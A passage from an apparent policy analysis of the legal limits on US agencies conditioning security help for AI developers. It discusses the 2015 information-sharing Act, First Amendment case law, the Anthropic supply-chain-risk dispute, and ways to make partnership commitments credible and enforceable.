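The 2015 Act encourages companies and agencies to exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as hostile internet addresses. Under section 1507 of Title 6 of the United States Code, the Act does not permit an agency to share indicators or award contracts on the condition that a company supplies indicators of its own. CISA therefore cannot rely on the Act if it withholds a list of hostile addresses from a developer because the developer never sends any back.

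This clause seems to rule out giving cyber threat indicators only to those who share their own. It does not mention model tests, security standards or staff vetting. A warning that a foreign officer is befriending an engineer at a conference would probably not count as a cyber threat indicator.

The clause also limits only what the Act itself allows. An agency may be able to demand more under another law, as the Pentagon does when it requires suppliers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. An agency that wanted to require reports from AI developers could look for similar authority in the laws that govern its work.

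As of mid-November 2026, the Act was due to expire in December, according to CNA. Congress had already let it lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. If it expires again, the limit on reciprocal conditions will end. So will the legal protection for companies that monitor their networks for threats and share what they find, and without it some monitoring might break wiretapping or surveillance laws. Agencies would then be freer to demand threat indicators in return for help, but developers' lawyers would be more reluctant to provide them.

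### Conditions that punish speech

The US Constitution limits every agency, whichever law it relies on. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may not deny someone a benefit because of their protected speech, even if they have no right to the benefit. So although NSPM-11 creates no right to security help, an agency cannot lawfully refuse to help a developer because the developer's chief executive criticised the president.

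The government has more freedom to set terms for the programme itself. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving federal money to fight HIV. Congress could decide what the money paid for, but it could not make the groups profess a belief to get it. By the same reasoning, an agency could require a developer to keep its briefings secret, but probably not to endorse the administration's AI policy. A duty to publish safety test results would be harder to judge. It compels speech, but courts tend to tolerate a duty to disclose facts about a product more readily than a duty to express an opinion.

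Proving that an agency has punished speech is difficult, and the two courts in the Anthropic dispute disagreed about it. The appeals court's majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept working with it. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon acted only after he refused the contract term.

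Lin relied more on what officials had written. Michael's memorandum said that the risk had increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press. The government also wanted to work with the company on Mythos after the designation, which is hard to explain if officials feared sabotage.

Both explanations may be partly right. Hegseth had said in advance that he would act if Anthropic refused the term, so the refusal was probably the trigger. But the Pentagon could have dealt with the refusal by buying from someone else. Its attempt to stop every defence contractor from trading with Anthropic looks more like punishment, and the criticism may well have made the response harsher.

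The appeals ruling gives agencies a fairly simple defence. Officials can write down a demand, call it essential, wait for the developer to refuse, and later cite the refusal as their reason. A developer has an even weaker case if its vetting requests merely slow down after its chief executive gives an unwelcome interview, because it has no written decision to challenge.

### Ways to make conditions credible

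If officials intend to warn every developer about attacks and reserve only additional help for members, they could promise this in writing. A developer could then leave the partnership without fearing that the FBI would fail to warn it about an attack.

Published criteria would help members know what they were agreeing to. For example, an agency might require an outside assessment of the network that holds the weights, reports of break-ins within 72 hours and 30 days' access to each new model before release. A developer could estimate the cost of complying, and officials could not quietly add a demand for unrestricted military use later. However, officials would also find it harder to exclude a company they had good reason to distrust if it met every requirement. A clause allowing exclusion for a specific, recorded security concern could address this, though officials could apply it too broadly.

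A company cannot always rely on getting notice and a chance to respond. The 2018 supply-chain law normally gives it both, but Hegseth found that an urgent national security interest required immediate action, and the appeals court accepted that Anthropic could respond afterwards. Anthropic says in its petition that the majority called the procedural faults harmless because a prior hearing would not have changed the decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A partnership agreement would therefore need to define urgency narrowly. The agreement might let the agency stop secret briefings on the day it suspects a leak, but require the agency to give reasons within ten days and finish any vetting already under way. An outside reviewer cleared to see the evidence could make the final decision.

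Even a signed contract may be hard to enforce when its subject is secret. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two aircraft makers argued that the Navy had withheld secret stealth technology they needed to finish a plane. The courts could not examine the claim without exposing state secrets, so the Supreme Court granted relief to neither side. A developer that complained about withheld intelligence could face the same problem. It would have a better chance of enforcing a promise to vet 200 people by June, because a judge can count completed checks without reading the files.

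The Anthropic dispute also suggests that the officials who buy AI should not control security help. Michael negotiated the contract for the Pentagon and then wrote the memorandum that called the company a security threat. An official who has just lost an argument with a supplier is badly placed to judge how dangerous it is. A separate body, with the firewalls that Hersman proposes, could keep protecting a developer while another office was in a contract dispute with it. But a president could still order that body to stop helping, just as Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

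Congress could make that harder, because a president cannot rescind a statute as Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum. In his analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen wants lawmakers to put the main elements of NSPM-11 into the annual defence and intelligence bills, which he thinks would turn them into "a clear, credible commitment". But Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing in the same piece, notes growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. A developer who shares that concern could start with a small exchange, such as one model test in return for 20 completed staff checks, and see whether the agency delivers.
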